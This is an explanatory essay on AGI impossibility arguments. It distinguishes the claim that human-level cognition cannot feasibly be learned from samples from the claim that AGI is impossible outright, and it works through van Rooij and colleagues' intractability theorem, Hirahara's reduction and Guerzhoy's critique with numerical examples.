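# Can human-level cognition be learned from data? The narrow claim and the claim that AGI is impossible

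## Two claims about AGI and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that handles about the range of cognitive tasks a person can. Most programs fall far short of that range. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chess program, which cannot do the dishes or diagnose a patient. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent left the room angry, and later use the scene in a novel. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind pursue AGI mainly through machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

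Some researchers think this method cannot work. Others think that no method can. The two positions are easy to state:

- The narrow claim: learning from samples of human behaviour cannot feasibly produce human-level cognition.
- The broad claim: no machine can reach human-level cognition by any route.

A sample of behaviour pairs a situation with something a person did or said in it. A route is a way of producing a system, defined by the information and feedback its makers can use. Learning from samples is one route. Others include fitting learned components into a hand-designed structure, letting a robot learn by acting in the world, and copying a brain.

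People move from the narrow claim, that human-level cognition can't be learned from data, to the broad claim, that AGI is impossible, without noticing. The abstract of the paper by van Rooij and colleagues makes this easy to do. It describes a formal proof that creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", without specifying how the systems would be created, but the theorem in the body of the paper concerns learning from samples. Someone who read only the abstract could mistake the result for a proof of the broad claim. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume, for the sake of the proof, that cognition is a form of computation, which someone who believes the broad claim would be unlikely to accept.

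### Target, route and strength

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as one demonstrating that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim". The paper collects several dozen such results with some bearing on AI and finds that certain theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. It therefore helps to establish what is supposed to be impossible, by which method, and how firmly it is ruled out before arguing over the proof.

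A human-level system is as capable as a person, however it works, while a human-like system behaves as people do, including making their errors. A pocket calculator is well above human level at arithmetic but not at all human-like, since it doesn't make the mistakes people make. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" without separating the two, although the problem they formalise requires human-like behaviour. The computer scientist William Rapaport does separate them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes simulating an agent, which means computing the same function by any means, from emulating it, which means computing that function in the same way, perhaps with the same algorithm. He also reports a remark by his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro that human-level intelligence is a range, and that AGI only has to fall within it.

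In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy objects to equating AGI with human-level AI because, he argues, humans are not general intelligences. He may well be right about humans, but the objection loses its force if "general" refers to the range of tasks a person can handle, which is how van Rooij and colleagues use it.

Some arguments are about whether a system understands what its words mean, rather than about ability or likeness. A system could in principle pass every test of ability, and a philosopher could still deny that it had this understanding.

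Arguments against AGI differ in which routes they rule out. An argument may exclude only training on text, learning from behavioural samples by any method, or every way of building AGI. Arguments also differ in strength. From strongest to weakest, the conclusion may be that AGI is logically impossible, uncomputable, intractable, infeasible for some decades, or merely not inevitable. In ordinary speech "impossible" covers most of these, but "uncomputable" and "intractable" have exact meanings, and much of the dispute depends on those meanings.

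### Computable, tractable, hard

A problem is computable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Sorting a list of names is computable. The standard example of a problem that is not computable, from Alan Turing, is determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always got this right. One could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then loops forever if H predicts it will stop and stops if H predicts it will loop. H would be wrong about that program either way, so no such H can exist, however much memory or speed the computer has.

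A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Sorting is tractable because even an inefficient method needs only about n² comparisons, or 10,000 for a hundred names. Suppose instead that the only way to solve a problem is to try every subset of the hundred names. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Such a problem is computable, since the machine would eventually finish, but it is intractable. Intractability describes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so small cases may still be manageable. For five names, the same method takes only 32 steps.

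The question also applies separately to running a program and to finding one. Van Rooij and colleagues allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, but they claim that finding a good one is intractable.

NP-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem is intractable. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A classic example is satisfiability (SAT), which is like drawing up a guest list under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carla stays away". Checking a finished list takes moments, but finding one that meets every condition may mean trying an enormous number of combinations. SAT is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP can be quickly translated into a SAT problem, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (that is, that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved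 it.

Even granting that belief, NP-hardness is a worst-case property. It means that no fast method solves every instance, but a given instance may still be easy. Suppose that each of the host's conditions mentions only two guests. "Ann or Bob" then means that if Ann stays away, Bob must come. The host can decide whether one guest comes, follow the consequences, and reverse the decision if they lead to a contradiction. This version, 2-SAT, is tractable for any number of guests.

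The same gap is central to the best-known reply to van Rooij and colleagues, Guerzhoy's (2024) *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Guerzhoy compares their conclusion to calling one particular SAT instance intractable because SAT is intractable in general. Human behaviour is the particular instance in this analogy, and he does not claim to have shown that it is an easy one.

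### Five statements on the three scales

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the newest statement of the broad claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, writing that "no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence". The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that the language modelling task "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the training data contain only the form of language. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) includes that line among its case studies. Respondents to a 2025 survey by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, expressed a much milder view. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing systems would produce AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues offer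 both a theorem and the verdict that talk of AGI's "inevitability" in the foreseeable future is "false and misleading".

| Statement | Target | Route excluded | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Human-level ability | Every route | Impossible |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, theorem | Human-like behaviour | Learning from samples | Intractable |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, on forecasts | Human-like or human-level | Machine learning | Not inevitable |
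| Bender and Koller | Understanding | Training on the form of language alone | Impossible in principle |
| AAAI respondents, in The Decoder | AGI | Scaling existing systems | Unlikely |

In their new paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system such as the brain. They say they do not take the dynamics of such a system to be uncomputable once known. This is a weaker position than their wording suggests, since they call their claim "modal and universal", and their earlier book, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, attributes the impossibility to "a priori reasons of mathematics". Rapaport had already objected that the book establishes only practical impossibility with present mathematics, not logical impossibility. Claiming that nobody will ever obtain this information is still very strong,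 but it differs from claiming that AGI is contradictory and needs a different kind of evidence.

Van Rooij and colleagues move in the other direction, from strong claims to weak ones. They start with intractability, go on to say that anything resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades or so, and end by denying that AGI is inevitable. The last claim is easy to support, because anyone who says that a search is bound to succeed in practice must show a method that will succeed in a realistic time, and nobody has produced one with a guarantee. Guerzhoy rejects the intractability proof but agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. The two sides disagree about the middle claim. To get from a worst-case theorem to "not for decades", one has to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and that the situations that matter are large enough for the growth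 in computation to make the problem impractical to solve.

Sometimes the wording does not settle how strong a claim is. The title of Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* sounds like the broad claim, but "will not" is a prediction. It could come true because AGI is impossible, because it is too expensive, or because people lose interest.

### What follows from what

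The broad claim implies the narrow one. If no route leads to human-level cognition, then learning from samples does not lead there either. This inference is valid only if both claims have the same target, and its conclusion can be no stronger than its premise. If the premise is that no route will succeed within thirty years, it follows only that learning from samples will not succeed within thirty years.

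The narrow claim does not imply that AGI is impossible. As far as anyone knows, seeing any feasible number of messages alongside their encrypted versions is not enough to work out how a modern secret-key cipher will encrypt the next one, yet anyone who has the design and the key can easily write the program. Guerzhoy uses cryptographic functions in much this way, as examples of behaviour that is easy to generate but that no learner can feasibly pick up from examples. The cipher shows only that something can be possible to build even if nobody can learn it from its outputs, and human cognition may be nothing like a cipher.

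A system that behaved as people do in every situation would also be able to do what people can do. So if human-level ability can't be achieved, neither can complete human-likeness. But human-level ability might be achievable even if complete human-likeness isn't, because a machine might do everything a person can without making the usual human mistakes, or while making strange new ones.

The problem that van Rooij and colleagues formalise requires only a program that picks human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance, not complete likeness. Landgrebe and Smith could accept that such a program is within reach, since they already accept that language models are good partial models of syntax. The broad claim therefore implies the narrow claim but not the theorem that people cite for it, so someone could believe that machines will never match humans and still think the proof is wrong.

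Arguments about understanding may imply neither claim. Even if Bender and Koller are right that form alone cannot teach meaning, a system trained on form might still do the work of a person, which would make the narrow claim false and leave their conclusion intact. An argument from meaning to ability also needs the premise that some tasks within the human range are beyond anything that lacks understanding. Bender and Koller offer a similar premise when they predict that models without a connection to the world will fail to produce language that is accurate about it. That prediction is about performance, so experiments can test it. Their claim about meaning is much harder to test. It also does not cover every machine, since, as Guerzhoy notes, they leave open that models with some grounding beyond text could learn meaning.

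*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues for an impossibility result that is even further from both claims: no computable procedure can certify without error or omission that a system is an AGI, including any procedure the system runs on itself. If this is correct, it limits verification. A machine could have every ability a person has even if no general procedure could confirm it, just as many programs stop although no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

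### Guerzhoy's taxonomy

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts the arguments by the kind of obstacle they allege. Its subject is scepticism about autoregressive language models, which produce text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. He holds the target fixed at human-level language generation. One possible standard for it, which he admits some sceptics would refuse, is that people cannot tell the output from human language in any context, even when experts probe the system's knowledge and reasoning. He then distinguishes five reasons why a language model might never get there:

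- Uncomputable: no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do it, so no language model can.
- Intractable: a computer could do it in principle, but not in a reasonable time.
- Unlearnable: a program that does it in reasonable time is possible, but a language model cannot learn to do it from a feasible amount of data.
- Unrepresentable: the model lacks the capacity to do it at all.
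- Category error: producing language as humans do is not a computational process in the first place.

For the first two, he distinguishes saying that a task is uncomputable, which needs a proof, from saying that it may be, which is a conjecture. Sceptics are not always careful about which claim they are making.

Guerzhoy puts the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems under "uncomputable". The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried about the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out which of one's beliefs a new fact should affect. The problem is intractable in general, but Fodor does not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy puts his argument under "may be intractable". He puts the "stochastic parrots" comparison under "unrepresentable" because he takes it to compare language models to n-gram models, which use only the last few words and cannot add two arbitrary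 integers. He finds three kinds of argument in one newspaper essay by Noam Chomsky and his co-authors, and he divides Bender and Koller's arguments between two categories, with their claim about meaning under "category error" and their prediction about accuracy under "unlearnable".

His main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to make a broader claim. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that human-level performance needs an internal model of the world, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl says it needs reasoning about interventions. Neither argument shows that a neural network could not contain such a model or reason this way, so the remaining question is whether a network can learn to do so from text. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is also about learnability, because the problem it proves intractable is learning.

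Part of this result comes from how Guerzhoy classifies sceptics' claims. When a sceptic says that language models do not encode some mechanism, he by default counts that as a claim about learnability, even if the sceptic meant something else. He bases this rule on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded domain. The rule has support even from Landgrebe and Smith, who disagree with nearly everyone about where AI is heading. They also conclude from these theorems that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, but they add that the theorems do not show that training will find the right function, or that there is a stable function to find.

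The kind of obstacle also determines which of the two claims an argument can support. If human-level language were uncomputable, intractable for any computer, or not a computational process at all, then no ordinary computer could produce it, however its program was made. That is close to the broad claim, but a machine might still work by physical processes that no Turing machine can reproduce. Penrose thinks human cognition may be a computation of this kind. By contrast, a sceptic who makes a learnability argument, as Guerzhoy defines it, accepts that the task is computable and tractable, meaning that a suitable program is possible, and disputes only whether a language model can learn the task from the data. To reach the broad claim, the sceptic must show separately that every other way of arriving at such a program also fails.

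## The proof that learning human-like behaviour from samples is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from samples is intractable. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions.

The proof is a reduction, the standard way of showing that a new problem is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also give a fast method for an old problem that computer scientists have good reason to think no fast method can solve.

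### What Dr. Ingenia has to work with

Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution, D. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and D determines how often each pair comes up. She can draw as many samples as she has time for, and she uses them to try to build a program that behaves approximately as people do.

Dr. Ingenia's data are much better than any real engineer's. Her samples contain no errors or irrelevant detail, and she can sample without bias. AI companies train their models largely on text from the internet, where a remark has often lost its context. Their engineers don't know for certain who wrote it, what prompted it, or how to divide a stretch of behaviour into separate acts.

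She can also use any learning method that finishes in polynomial time, including training a neural network, evolving programs by trial and error, and methods that nobody has invented yet. The theorem can be this general because the proof depends only on what the method returns. The method can use only the samples, although van Rooij and colleagues later draw wider conclusions.

The remaining concessions concern what Dr. Ingenia has to find. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, so she can be sure that at least one suitable algorithm exists, the one that produces the human behaviour in her samples. Many algorithms that match human behaviour less closely might also be good enough. Her method can fail nearly every time, and when it succeeds, the program it produces only has to do slightly better than choosing at random.

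Dr. Ingenia's task is deliberately easy, so that its difficulty is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. If her task is intractable, the same task with worse data and a stricter target should be at least as hard.

### The problem in symbols

The formal name of her task is AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia starts with a whole number K and access to the source D. She has to produce a program L_A, at most K bits long, that carries out some algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm has to satisfy this inequality:

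Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

In words, when the program meets a random situation, its probability of doing something a person might do has to be a little higher than it would be for a random choice. The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, gives n = 24,000.
- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits and drawn at random from D.
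- B is the set of all the behaviours the program can choose from. Each one is a string of m bits, so |B|, the number of behaviours, is 2ᵐ.
- B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. Someone choosing at random from B would pick one of these with probability |B_s|/|B|, which is the chance level.
- K is the maximum length of the program. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the computer memory that Dr. Ingenia has for storing her program.
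- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance.
- δ(n) is the probability that the method produces a good enough program at all, since it might draw an unlucky set of samples.

Suppose that n = 100 and m = 10, so there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and that people might display four of them in any situation. The chance level is 4/1,024, or about 0.4 percent. If ε(n) is 1/n, or 1 percent, the program has to choose a human-like behaviour about 1.4 percent of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n, the method can return a useless program 99 times out of 100.

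Dr. Ingenia can make ε(n) and δ(n) even smaller, provided that they remain "non-negligible". A function of n is non-negligible if, once n is large enough, it is always at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. So 1/n and 1/n³ are non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ is not. This distinction matters because repeated attempts can make up for a small chance of success only if the chance isn't too small. At n = 100, about a million attempts will usually produce a success if the success rate is 1/n³, but it takes around 10³⁰ if the rate is 1/2ⁿ. With a rate of 1/n³, the number of attempts needed grows only as a polynomial in n.

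The definition is also lenient because it checks only whether the program's choice is in B_s. A program that answered every greeting with "hello" would score perfectly on greetings, even though people vary their replies. The definition simplifies human behaviour by assuming that every situation has the same number of human-like options, because otherwise there would be no single chance level to beat.

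Dr. Ingenia can choose the language she writes her programs in. Van Rooij and colleagues require only that it can express simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines (programs with a fixed number of internal states). This excludes languages so weak that nothing written in them could resemble human cognition.

### Perfect or no better than chance

The old problem in the reduction is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It also involves a source of samples, but each sample is now a string x of n bits with a label y that is either 0 or 1. There is a size limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

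1. Some efficient program of size at most k gives the right label every time.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, gives the right label with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)).

The task is to decide which case holds. Here γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. (Van Rooij and colleagues write it as δ, but it is unrelated to δ(n).) With n = 100 and γ = 0.1, for example, the extra term in case 2 is about 10⁻¹⁹, so no program within the size limit does noticeably better than a coin toss.

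Van Rooij and colleagues admit that this is "a somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to human cognition. They chose it because it was already known to be hard. The problem is harder than it first looks. A perfect program is very different from a coin toss, but one needs the perfect program to see the difference, and there are about 2ᵏ candidates.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that deciding between the two cases is NP-hard. Ker-I Ko had raised the underlying question of how hard it is to tell whether a short, fast program fits a given set of labelled examples some three decades earlier. Ko also showed that most of the usual proof techniques in complexity theory could not establish that this problem is NP-hard.

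The construction in Hirahara's proof explains why the size limit matters. It begins with a puzzle: find the smallest group of employees who can open a bank vault, given a rule made up of "and" and "or". If the rule is "Ann and Bob, or else Bob and Carla and Dan", the smallest group is Ann and Bob. For long rules, finding the smallest group is NP-hard, and so is getting reasonably close to its size.

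Hirahara turns the puzzle into a prediction task. Each example's label is a secret bit chosen by a coin toss. The secret is split into shares, one for each employee, so that any group that can open the vault can recover the secret by combining its shares, while any other group learns nothing about it. If the rule is "Ann and Bob", for instance, Ann's share is a random bit, and Bob's share is the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if the secret is 1. Either share alone is just a random bit, but Ann and Bob can recover the secret by checking whether their bits match.

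Finally, encrypt each employee's share with their own long random key, which stays the same in every example. The string x consists of all the encrypted shares. To predict the label, a program has to recover the secret from them.

A program that contains the keys of a group that can open the vault will always get the label right. But random keys can't be compressed, so if each key is 1,000 bits long, a 10,000-bit program has room for only about ten. If ten employees can open the vault together, a perfect program of about that size exists. If even the smallest successful group is much larger than ten, any program of that size lacks the keys it needs. The shares it can decrypt contain no information about the secret, and Hirahara shows that the rest are effectively random noise to the program, so its guesses are no better than chance. A fast way to distinguish the case where a perfect program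 exists from the case where no program of that size beats chance would therefore also distinguish small groups from large ones, which is NP-hard.

The problem stays hard even if the solver can inspect the mechanism that generates the examples, including the access rule and every key. The solver still cannot quickly work out whether a small number of the keys would be enough.

The result depends on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Hirahara's construction uses random keys and has a small chance of failing, and Dr. Ingenia's method also relies on random samples. The proof therefore assumes that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even one that may toss coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. Complexity theorists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve in polynomial time. This assumption implies P ≠ NP and, like P ≠ NP,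 is widely believed but unproven.

Van Rooij and colleagues can set such a low target for Dr. Ingenia because the margin in case 2 is tiny. Most earlier hardness results of this type left a fixed gap between chance and the best accuracy a short program could reach in the corresponding case, and Hirahara knew of none with a margin as small as this one. If short programs could reach 55 percent accuracy in case 2, a learner guaranteed to reach only 51 percent would not help tell the two cases apart.

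### From a learner to an answer

Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to build a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which works as follows:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so the chance level is 1/2.
2. Run the learner on samples from this source, with its size limit K set equal to k.
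3. Repeat this many times with new samples, and keep the program from each run.
4. Draw fresh samples and count how often each program gives the right label.
5. Take the program with the highest score. If it clearly beats chance, answer yes, meaning that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer no.

The second step assumes a learner that works on any source, even one unrelated to human behaviour. Guerzhoy objects to this assumption.

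In case 1, a perfect program exists within the size limit, so the learner's guarantee applies. Each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance by at least ε(n), so with enough runs, at least one will almost certainly succeed. In case 2, no good program exists within the limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The learner might return anything, or run past its usual time, in which case it can be stopped. This doesn't affect the answer, because any program it returns will score about 50 percent in the test.

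For example, 500 runs of the learner are enough if n = 100 and δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n, or 0.01. Each run then fails with probability at most 0.99, so the probability that 500 independent runs all fail is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. In case 1, at least one of the 500 programs therefore almost certainly has a true accuracy of 51 percent or more, while in case 2 they are all at 50 percent, give or take a negligible amount.

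The test has to be precise enough to tell 51 percent from 50. It also has to use fresh samples, because a program might do well on the samples it came from just by memorising some of them. The procedure picks the best of 500 scores, and with only 1,000 test samples, the luckiest of 500 useless programs could easily score around 55 percent.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a number of samples that is large enough. If one tests a program on N independent samples, the probability that its measured accuracy is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). For 500 programs, the probability that any of the measurements is off by that much is at most 500 times as large, or 1,000·exp(−2Nt²). Setting t to 0.005 and requiring this probability to be at most 1 percent gives

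N = ln(100,000) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 230,000.

The procedure can use the same 230,000 samples to test all 500 programs. With 99 percent confidence, every measured score is then within half a percentage point of the true score, and the procedure can answer yes if the best score is above 50.5 percent and no otherwise. In case 1 it errs only if every run failed or some measurement was too far off, and the probability of this is below 2 percent. In case 2 the probability of error is about 1 percent.

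The whole test takes 500 × 230,000 program runs, or 115 million, which is manageable if the programs are fast. At n = 1,000, with δ(n) and ε(n) still equal to 1/n, the procedure needs 5,000 runs of the learner and about 28 million test samples. These numbers grow quickly, but only polynomially. So if the learner ran in polynomial time, the whole procedure would too, and it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance with only a small probability of error. Assuming NP ⊄ BPP, no such procedure exists, so no such learner exists either, which is the Ingenia theorem.

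### Why the size limit matters

Setting K equal to k ensures that the procedure answers no in case 2. It answers no when none of the learner's programs beats chance. In case 2, this is guaranteed only because the learner must keep its programs within the length limit, and no program that short beats chance. Without the limit, the learner might return a longer program that predicts the labels perfectly. The procedure would then answer yes in both cases and could not tell them apart.

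In Hirahara's construction, a longer program of this kind always exists, since a program with room for every employee's key can recover the secret. It is also easy to find. The label is 0 if the sum of certain bits of x is even and 1 if it is odd. Finding those bits means solving a set of linear equations, one for each sample, which Gaussian elimination does quickly. For n = 100, little more than a hundred samples are enough. As Hirahara points out, finding a rule that fits the examples is easy, and the hard part is deciding whether a short program can express such a rule.

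Hirahara's theorem rules out success in case 2 even for programs somewhat longer than k. The extended limit exceeds k by a factor that grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, and Hirahara suggests that a much larger factor may be achievable. Whatever the factor, the extended limit must stay below about n bits. The rule that Gaussian elimination finds takes only about n bits to write down, one for each position in x to indicate whether that bit belongs in the sum, so if the limit were comfortably larger than n, this rule would fit within it and case 2 could never arise.

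So in the instances that make this problem hard, the program has to be shorter, roughly speaking, than the description of a single situation. In large neural networks, the program is the longer of the two. A large language model's weights take up many gigabytes, far more than any text it receives as input. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can always buy more memory and work with a larger K. Enough memory for a rule of n bits would make her problem easy on any one of Hirahara's sources. The theorem still holds, because for any K there are harder sources with longer situations. But this proof does not show that learning is intractable for an engineer whose programs can be much longer than the situations they deal with.

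Hirahara's second main theorem does allow programs far longer than their inputs, but in its version of case 2, programs within the limit may still beat chance by a non-negligible amount. The theorem therefore can't support a target as low as Dr. Ingenia's. If programs may have any length up to a polynomial in n, nobody has shown that learning is NP-hard. Hirahara calls this an outstanding open question and cites earlier work showing that one common type of reduction cannot settle it unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

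A stronger assumption would also remove the limit. In the 1984 paper that founded the mathematical theory of learning, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant noted that proofs that learning is hard can rest on cryptography. If secure ciphers exist, no fast method can learn every efficiently computable function from samples, even if it may return a program of any practical length. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore have proved a version of their theorem with a much more generous K by assuming that secure cryptography is possible, which is a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP.

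No one has ruled out that the weaker assumption is true and the stronger one false. In Pessiland, a hypothetical world of this kind, typical instances of some NP problems are hard, as well as the worst ones, but there are no one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most cryptography depends on. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP problems are hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to estimate to within a certain factor the length of the shortest program that fits some data. Their result applies to a setting where the data need not fit any program perfectly.

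## Whether the proof applies to human behaviour

The learner in the proof has to work on any source of samples, including one built from Hirahara's vault puzzle, whereas Dr. Ingenia only needs a learner that works on samples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy bases his objection on this difference. He posted it as a preprint in 2024, and it appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

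He accepts that the reduction can work if the learner must cope with every source, but he objects that van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove something else.

### Two meanings of D

In the story of Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of situations and behaviours that an observer would find among people, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy argues that the conclusion depends on switching between these meanings.

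On the first meaning, the name AI-by-Learning is accurate, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that problem. An engineer might have a method that learns from human samples but fails on vault puzzles, and it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance. On the second meaning, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning becomes the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that some of these functions probably cannot be learned efficiently.

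The two meanings differ greatly because human behaviour has so much structure. If the situations are photographs, neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other and small shapes combine into larger ones. If the behaviours are chess moves, they nearly always obey the rules of chess. Facts like these exclude far more distributions in advance than the requirement that a fast program can sample from D. For example, a program that types random letters meets that requirement, but its output does not resemble human speech.

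This also undermines the idea that the real task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her clean data and a low target, but harder by requiring her method to succeed on every source. Opening every lock ever made may be impossible even with perfect tools, but that wouldn't tell us much about whether a locksmith with rusty tools could open one particular door.

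### The ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on it that labelled new photographs much more accurately than earlier programs had. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics of the proof would not change if "image recognition in ImageNet" replaced "AGI" throughout, because the proof uses no fact about D except that a fast program can sample from it. The photographs would be the situations and the labels would be the behaviours, and the conclusion would be that learning to label ImageNet is intractable.

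People have trained networks that do this, so at least one of these must be true: the formal problem fails to capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, the proof is flawed, or the 2012 network succeeded at an intractable task.

A defender could try the third option, perhaps adding that the network does not see as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research showing that such networks model human vision poorly. Guerzhoy therefore offers a clearly tractable task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to add up the pixel values and divide by the number of pixels. The same substitution would make learning this task intractable too.

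The 2012 network took in images 224 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value. Each image therefore had about 1.2 million bits, or fifty times as many as a page of text. This makes it hard for the defender to argue that such images are among the "trivially simple situations" in which van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical. Counting only the relevant information in an image would make n smaller, but working out which information is relevant is a large part of what the network had to learn.

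### One source among many

The theorem is that for every fast learner, there is some source it fails to learn. The claim that AGI is impossible requires that all fast learners fail on the same source, human behaviour. The theorem doesn't imply this, just as the fact that every chess player has lost to somebody doesn't imply that one person has beaten every chess player.

Guerzhoy makes the same point with a comparison to SAT, and engineering practice supports it. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT instances with hundreds of thousands of variables, because real designs have structure that the software can exploit. The same software can fail on other instances with a few hundred variables, so even the size of an instance doesn't determine whether it is easy or hard.

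Neither Guerzhoy nor van Rooij and colleagues have shown whether human behaviour is a source that is hard to learn. Even a proof that most sources are hard to learn would not settle this, because human behaviour is not a random choice from the possible sources.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the much stronger claim that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Its reasons are that a solver can exploit a regularity in the particular instance, settle for an approximate or probabilistic answer, or find a way around the problem. Allowing approximate or probabilistic answers doesn't help against the Ingenia theorem, which already lets the learner toss coins and be wrong nearly all the time. The appeal to regularities does help, and is essentially Guerzhoy's objection. Ciphers are a counterexample to the post's general claim, because their security depends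 on computational hardness and people rely on it every day.

Human behaviour, taken by itself, also can't be intractable to learn in the proof's sense if, as van Rooij and colleagues suppose, some program of acceptable length behaves as people do. A "learning method" could ignore its samples and simply print that program. It would be fast and always succeed on human behaviour, so by the proof's definitions it is a tractable method for this one source. The method is no use to an engineer who doesn't already know what it should print, but it shows that this kind of intractability is a property of a whole collection of problems, and that a single problem with a short enough answer can't have it. The question engineers care about depends on how much they can already know about human behaviour before they look at the samples, which the formal problem has no way to represent.

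### How low the bar is

Another way to judge the theorem's relevance to people is to look at what passing its test requires. The following example is invented and comes from neither side of the dispute.

Suppose that every behaviour is a written reply of exactly 100 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible replies, or about 10¹⁴³. Now take a program that ignores the situation and always replies:

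*thanks for telling me i am not sure what to think yet so let me sleep on it and get back to you soon*

Suppose a person might say this in 1 situation out of 200, so the program's behaviour is human-like 0.5 percent of the time. For the chance level, assume generously that people might give 10⁵⁰ different replies in each situation. Typing 100 characters at random would produce one of them with probability 10⁵⁰/10¹⁴³, or 10⁻⁹³. The fixed reply is therefore human-like about 10⁹⁰ times as often as random typing.

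It also has to beat chance by the margin ε(n). If each situation is a page of text, with n = 24,000, and ε(n) is 1/n, the margin is about 0.004 percent. The fixed reply beats chance by more than a hundred times that margin.

Success at one value of n isn't enough, because the bar is defined as n grows. The margin may shrink, but only polynomially, so it matters how quickly the reply becomes unsuitable as situations get longer. If it suits 1 in 200 one-page letters, 1 in 400 two-page letters, 1 in 600 three-page letters, and so on, it stays above the bar however long the letters get. If each extra page halves the share of letters it suits, it eventually falls below. Nobody seems to have measured this, though a promise to sleep on it may well suit a long letter better than a short one. People never face situations of unlimited length, so any answer about growing n concerns an idealised version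 of human behaviour.

If the slower decline is right, a program that always answers with the same vague sentence solves AI-by-Learning for human correspondence without learning anything. This wouldn't refute the theorem, because the sources that Hirahara constructs have only two, equally likely labels, so a program that always gives the same answer does no better than chance. But human behaviour is full of habits and stock phrases, and a program can beat chance by exploiting any of them. It is hard to believe that people are among the sources for which even beating chance is out of reach.

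The example also casts doubt on van Rooij and colleagues' claim that any AI produced in practice fails to meet the theorem's low standard. If a fixed reply can meet it, a modern chatbot surely can. They also predict that such systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but this can be true of a highly accurate system. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible situations. If all were equally likely, a program that was right 99 percent of the time would still be wrong in about 10²⁸ of them.

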